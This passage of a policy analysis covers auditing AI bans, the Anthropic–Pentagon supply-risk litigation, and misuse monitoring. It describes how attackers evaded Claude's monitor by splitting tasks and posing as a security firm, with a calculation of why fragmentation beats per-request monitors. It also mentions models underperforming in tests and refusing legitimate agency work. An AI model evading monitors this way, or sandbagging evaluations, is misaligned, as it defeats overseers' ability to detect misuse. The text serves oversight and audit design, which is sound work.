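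The limit on surveillance is harder to defend as engineering advice. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its larger complaint was that the law allowed too much surveillance. That is a political judgment, on which a company has no special authority. A company may still decline to sell. Even the California court, which ruled for Anthropic, said the department was free to choose another vendor. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

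The worry about a veto is less serious because the department had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. This weakens the government's case for punishing Anthropic, but it also shows that one supplier's use ban can prevent little, since the department could still pursue the same uses with another company's model.

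### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared act | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Includes manipulating a product to deny its function |
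| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The refused contract term, not Anthropic's advocacy, caused the exclusion |
| Notice before the measures | Required | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model it had delivered, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was that the department could not trust Anthropic, largely because of its criticism in the press. The court thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. For example, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy.

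The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. But the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using an old one forever. The department could therefore fear that Anthropic would train its contractual limits into a later model.

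This fear has some basis. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Department of Defense and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before approving it, and could reject one that refused military work. Those tests might miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual operation. But any supplier that trains its own models could introduce such a refusal, so this risk alone does not explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

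In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She argued that the statute did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions, and that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between compliance and designation. Her reading seems better for a contractual use limit, because a supplier that states its terms in advance gives the buyer a chance to refuse them. The majority answered that the buyer also needs protection from a supplier that might later enforce those terms through the product.

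The majority also excused the department from looking for a narrower remedy. The parties disagreed about only two uses, so the department might have kept Claude for others, such as translation or logistics, and bought another model for those two. The court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use by every main contractor. The ban therefore covered the whole product, partly because separating the uses would have taken too much work.

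The designation under the 2018 act remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government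 was expected to appeal the California judgment.

### Who could have seen a breach

Anthropic could not have monitored compliance with the limits it was defending. Its role ended when it delivered the model to the department or a main contractor, and it could not view the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce.

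Anthropic would therefore have had to rely on someone else, such as an official, a contractor or a journalist, to report a breach. Asking questions was risky too. Michael's memo said Anthropic was a risk partly because one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic, however, suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the use.

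Even full access to the prompts would not always have shown whether the department was using Claude for mass surveillance. An analyst might give Claude 400 messages and ask for a list of everyone the sender had met. Claude would do the same work whether the sender was a foreign general or a schoolteacher in Ohio. An observer would also need to know whose messages they were, how the department got them and how many other people it was profiling.

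Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. A model may label a vehicle in a drone image as a missile launcher. An officer may then decide whether to fire, or other software may fire automatically. The prompt and the answer can be identical in both cases, because the forbidden step happens outside the model. A capability ban would not help, since a model unable to identify vehicles or summarise messages would also be useless for the intelligence work both sides accepted.

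The department could have checked for breaches itself. It controls the networks, and its inspectors could compare stored prompts with records of operations, if it kept both. But an organisation that is checked only by its own staff has a conflict of interest, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to verify the result. Unlike the duties that EU law places on deployers, Anthropic's limits depended only on the contract, so the department could avoid them by using a supplier willing to sign without them.

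The limits may still have had some effect. A department lawyer who sees that a contract forbids mass surveillance may block a project without Anthropic hearing of it. Hegseth insisted on removing limits that the company could not enforce, which suggests he expected them to constrain someone.

### What developers can see of commercial customers

Anthropic can see much more of what its commercial customers do, because its classifiers and account monitoring cover their traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports about accounts they have closed for hacking, fraud or propaganda.

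In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. They divided the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. The contract forbade this use, but Anthropic's monitoring did not detect it until September, after some of the attacks had succeeded. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the accounts it identified.

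Splitting a job into small tasks helps an attacker evade a monitor that judges each request mostly on its own. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of requests that reveal a whole plan but only 2% of requests for a fragment of it. If the failures are independent, a job split into 20 fragments has only about a one in three chance of triggering any flag. Even if a fragment is flagged, a reviewer who looks at it alone may see an ordinary question about a network. The developer can use stored conversations to connect the fragments, but an attacker can make this harder by spreading them over several accounts or several developers' models.

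If a user gives a false identity, a reviewer lacks the context to tell authorised security testing from an attack. It is easier for the developer to check that a security firm exists than to check who authorised a particular test.

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their conversations after replying. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The developer can still screen each exchange as it happens, but has far less material for finding patterns that emerge over weeks. The licence of a downloaded model may contain the same usage policy, but the developer will learn of a breach only from events outside the model.

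Misuse reports are therefore good evidence that certain abuses occur, but not of how common they are. If a developer closes 50 accounts for fraud one year and 100 the next, fraud may have doubled, or the developer may have become better at finding it, since neither figure includes the fraud it missed.

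## What an audit can establish under each kind of ban

In an audit, someone independent of the company checks a claim against evidence. The wording of a ban largely determines what the claim is, how much access the auditor needs and how useful the result is.

| Wording | Claim to check | Evidence and access | What a fail proves | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ban | The system cannot do the forbidden thing | A version without safeguards, the means to fine-tune it, and tools | The system can do it | This tester, with this much effort, did not find the ability |
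| Purpose ban | Nobody made or sold the system for the forbidden thing | Design records, training data, internal tests, marketing | Somebody had the forbidden purpose | The records examined show no such purpose |
| Conditional ban | The safeguards hold against a stated attacker | The product as customers get it, and records of repairs | An attacker of that strength can get through | The attackers in this test did not get through |
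| Use ban | This organisation did not do the forbidden thing | Logs, instructions, decisions, affected people | A particular breach | The cases examined contain no breach |

### Testing for a capability

Under a capability ban, an audit can establish that a model has a banned ability. If a tester gets the model to write working attack code and can repeat the result, the model has that ability, however many earlier attempts failed. If the tester doesn't succeed, the audit shows only that the prompts, tools and training that tester used did not bring the ability out.

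Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this difference as a change in the odds that the model has the ability. Suppose a test wrongly reports a success one time in 100, perhaps because the grader mistakes plausible nonsense for a working recipe. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds by about 100. Finding no successes, even after thousands of prompts, hardly changes the odds that some other method would succeed. Models can also underperform in tests, so a low score may understate what they can do.

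If a test fixed the subject, the amount of retraining and the maximum allowed score, two auditors who followed it would nearly always agree. A pass would still show only that the model stayed below that score under those conditions.

### No failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 10,000 requests and gets no forbidden reply. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the n trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor finds the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

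(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the auditor would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For a chatbot with ten million conversations a day, a rate at that bound would still mean 3,000 harmful replies a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

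Trials are often less independent than they look. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 replies from each model using 90 prompts, or about 100 replies per prompt. Repeating a prompt helps show how often it fails. But if each prompt fails either nearly always or almost never, 9,000 replies without a failure are little better than 90 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 100. The study also counts failures in three ways. The strictest count includes only harmful replies, and the broadest also includes gibberish. An auditor should choose a definition before testing, because a company will prefer one that its model passes.

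Clean results are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur compares pairs of possible failure rates, one twice the other, for a test with 520 prompts, the size of the public test AdvBench. A clean result favours 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Even 100,000 clean trials would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests of this type.

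*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to forecast the risk over many more requests. The researchers estimated each request's probability of producing a forbidden reply, which can be tiny without being zero. The logarithm of the worst request's probability tended to shrink toward zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The method then predicts that the worst of 100,000 will succeed about once in 60. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. To do this with little computation, an auditor would need access to the model's probabilities as well as its replies.

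Both calculations are valid only if the test requests resemble the real ones. An auditor can approximate ordinary customers' requests by sampling past traffic. A determined attacker's requests are not a random sample, because the attacker changes a request until it works, then reuses and shares it. Suppose a filter fails on one phrasing in a million. An auditor who tries 10,000 random phrasings has about a 1% chance of finding it, but once an attacker finds it, the filter fails every time that attacker uses it. The upper bound of 3 in 10,000 does not apply to that attacker. Jones and colleagues likewise limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt to the model's replies.

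### Purpose and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under a purpose ban, the auditor spends more time reading than testing. A company can rewrite its instructions and sales material, so work it had no reason to do for its stated purpose is more revealing. If the company behind the "swimwear try-on studio" trained its app on pairs of clothed and nude photographs, and its engineers rate each version by how convincing the nudes look, the records of that work are good evidence of a forbidden purpose, whatever the app is called.

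A pass is less informative, because a company may have discussed the real purpose in messages that the auditor never saw. Even an accurate pass may be of little use for a general-purpose model. The records will show that nobody built the model to undress people, but the auditor still won't know whether it does so on request.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a purpose ban that inspectors can check. Many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses, so the treaty does not ban them outright. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Inspectors can therefore check compliance partly by measuring quantities.

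The treaty also has three lists of chemicals with different levels of control. Sarin, a nerve agent, is on the strictest list, and a country may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on that list, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas, is on the second. Phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, is on the third. Countries declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then compare the declarations with the equipment, stocks and records on site.

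The lists guide inspections, but the ban covers more than the chemicals on them. Chlorine is not listed, because industry uses it widely, but using it as a weapon still violates the treaty, and the organisation's investigators found that it had been used this way in Syria.

An AI law could copy this structure by forbidding certain purposes and requiring developers to declare selected activities, such as training on dangerous viral genomes or releasing a model fine-tuned on nude photographs. An auditor could then check whether the data and computing power fit the declared purpose. But an inventory of what a developer holds would not reveal that a model had been diverted, because anyone with the weights can copy them in minutes and use one copy for research and another for harm. With a chemical such as thiodiglycol, moving it elsewhere or turning it into mustard gas leaves less in stock.

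### Attacking the safeguards

A conditional ban is testable only if the regulator specifies the attacker, how much effort the attacker can make, what counts as breaking the safeguards and how many failures are allowed. For example, a standard could require that two specialists with ordinary customer accounts, 40 hours and $5,000 of computing get useful answers to no more than one of 20 forbidden questions. The published results on safeguards already come close to this form because they are measured in expert hours or dollars. The standard describes an attacker, so the auditor does not have to assume that attackers behave like ordinary customers.

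The auditor should attack the product that customers get, then switch off its protective layers one at a time to see which ones stopped the attacks. The auditor must also confirm that the company did not supply a specially protected version for the test.

A pass means little if the attackers are unskilled. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign would break 90% of badly protected systems and 10% of well protected ones. If such a campaign fails, the odds that the system is well protected rise ninefold. An auditor using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign would break 90% of both kinds of system, its failure doesn't help the auditor tell them apart.

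An auditor can check the testing team's skill by giving it both the real product and a deliberately weakened copy, without saying which is which. If the team breaks the weakened copy in an afternoon but cannot break the real product in 40 hours, the pass is evidence that the product is hard to break. If the team breaks neither, the auditor needs a better team.

Even skilled teams will sometimes disagree. If 30% of competent teams would break a product within the limit, two teams working independently would reach opposite verdicts 42% of the time. If only 2% would break it, they would disagree about 4% of the time. A regulator can reduce this problem by supplementing fresh attacks with a secret, regularly updated collection of known ones that any auditor can rerun.

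### Checking what an organisation did

A use ban allows a more ordinary audit. To find out whether the letting agency in the earlier example scored applicants by their quarrels on social media, the auditor can read the agency's instructions to the language model, compare the logs with the agency's decisions and interview rejected applicants. The auditor can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant has quarrelled online. An instruction to deduct points for quarrels and a rejection that resulted from it together prove a breach, so the auditor does not need to test what the model can do.

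The statistics are also easier, because the auditor can sample real cases and doesn't have to guess whether the sample resembles real use. Suppose the agency rejected 2,000 people last year and the auditor picks 100 of them at random. If none of the 100 files shows a social media score, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 60 of the 2,000 do.

An audit of a use ban can miss violations if the records are incomplete. An agency's employee may have used a chatbot on a private phone, or the agency may have deleted its logs. The developer often can't supply the missing records. Anthropic, for example, could not see the prompts that the US Department of Defense gave its models. A law can help by requiring deployers to keep records and by letting an authority draw conclusions against those who destroy them.

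### What audit laws require so far

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of leading AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits from 1 January 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require such audits.

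The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the safety documents it publishes. It may insist that the auditor read them at the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted version, which makes it harder for them to check whether the auditor did a good job. A developer that fails to have an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

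Under the act, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, chiefly to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act does not ban any capability or require the auditor to attack the model. The developer sets the thresholds in its framework, as under California's SB 53. The auditor can test a specific promise, such as that no jailbreak will cost less than $10,000, but if the developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor can do little more than check that someone considered which safeguards were appropriate.

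There may also be too few people to do the audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The law tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but accountants developed those standards for financial statements, and the standards do not specify how long auditors should spend attacking a chatbot to test it.

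The EU relies more on a regulator that can examine models itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or when it is investigating serious risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The office could use these powers for attack tests as well as document reviews, but it does not have to examine every model each year.

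Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories should have qualified outsiders evaluate their most advanced models. A signatory may skip this step if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help increase their number.

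*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so readers of an audit report know how much confidence to place in it.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, testing through an interface, some internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
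| 2, moderate | Several months, partial access to the model's internals, extensive documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed models | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, full access, extensive monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

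They recommend level 1 for leading developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but a $1 million audit would equal only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered by the Illinois act.

The levels also show how the choice of ban affects the access an auditor needs. An auditor can attack a product's safeguards at level 1 and confirm at level 2 that customers get the version that was tested. Confirming that a company has no undisclosed model with a forbidden ability requires level 3 or 4. An auditor checking the letting agency needs none of this access to the developer.

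An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a major change to a model. Without such a rule, an annual audit like the one in Illinois may describe a product the company has already replaced.

### When the forbidden output is a crime

Auditors usually test safeguards by trying to obtain what the safeguards should block. With child sexual abuse images, succeeding may itself be a crime. Hanson (2025), writing for the UK's Home Office in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the law prevented companies from testing whether a model could produce such images, or exposed them to serious legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. An auditor under the same law can inspect the training data and the filter's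 rules, but cannot find out what gets past the safeguards without legal risk.

Recital 13 of the European Union's 2026 regulation states that the ban on systems producing abuse images should not prevent legitimate testing for compliance. But the exception depends on a "without right" defence in national law, according to the text of point (bb) in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A laboratory in a country without a suitable defence therefore can't rely on the recital alone. The problem is smaller for fake intimate images of adults, because a tester can use photographs of volunteers who have explicitly consented.

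In the UK, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations creating a defence for authorised testers. They could investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which is a question of purpose. They could also test whether it "may be used" to create such material, which is a question of capability. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects no tester until the Secretary of State has made the regulations and authorised that tester.

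The defence can cover creating abuse images, possessing a tool for making them and creating fake intimate images of adults. The act's list of offences does not include the supply offence in section 66I, so a tester who fine-tunes an open-weight model to find out how easily it becomes a nudification tool might have to rely on that section's own "all reasonable steps" defence. The Secretary of State can add section 66I to the list, and should, because the same test is relevant under the EU's rules to whether an alteration is "significant".

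### Repeatable results and the charge of paperwork

A capability ban that sets no limit on effort is the hardest to audit, because no amount of testing can prove that a company complies. Adding a fixed test makes the audit highly repeatable, but only for narrow technical knowledge. Under a purpose ban, audits give fairly consistent results for specialised products but establish little about general ones. Under a use ban, two auditors who read the same instructions and decisions should usually agree, but they are not auditing the provider.

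A conditional ban gives the provider of a general-purpose model the most useful pass-or-fail audit, provided a regulator specifies what kind of attacker to test against, how much effort the attacker makes, and what failures are tolerated. Neither the EU's ban on tools for fake intimate images nor California's Adam's Law yet specifies all three, so two honest auditors could find the same weaknesses and reach opposite verdicts.

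Critics can object that safeguard audits reward paperwork. A large company can produce risk assessments and meeting minutes faster than an auditor can read them, while a small one with better filters fails because it has no policy document. Brundage and colleagues partly share this worry and warn against letting audits become a "checkbox exercise". The objection is strong against the Illinois act, under which a company with a vague framework and neat records could receive a good report without anyone trying to break its product.

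The objection that audits reward paperwork over working safeguards is much weaker when the audit includes attacks, because a policy document does not stop a jailbreak. A regulator could require auditors to publish how much effort they spent, how many attacks succeeded and how many harmless requests the product refused. A small company with better filters could then use those results to show that they work.

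Even when an audit uses attack tests, developers have an incentive to hire a lenient auditor, who may choose weak attackers or stop early. Illinois forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but the developer still selects the auditor and can choose another the following year. To discourage leniency, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Having the regulator assign auditors would address the problem more directly.

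Dated records of a company's earlier repairs also give the auditor a reasonable idea of how quickly it will respond to a new jailbreak. A test run in March cannot show this for a jailbreak published in June.
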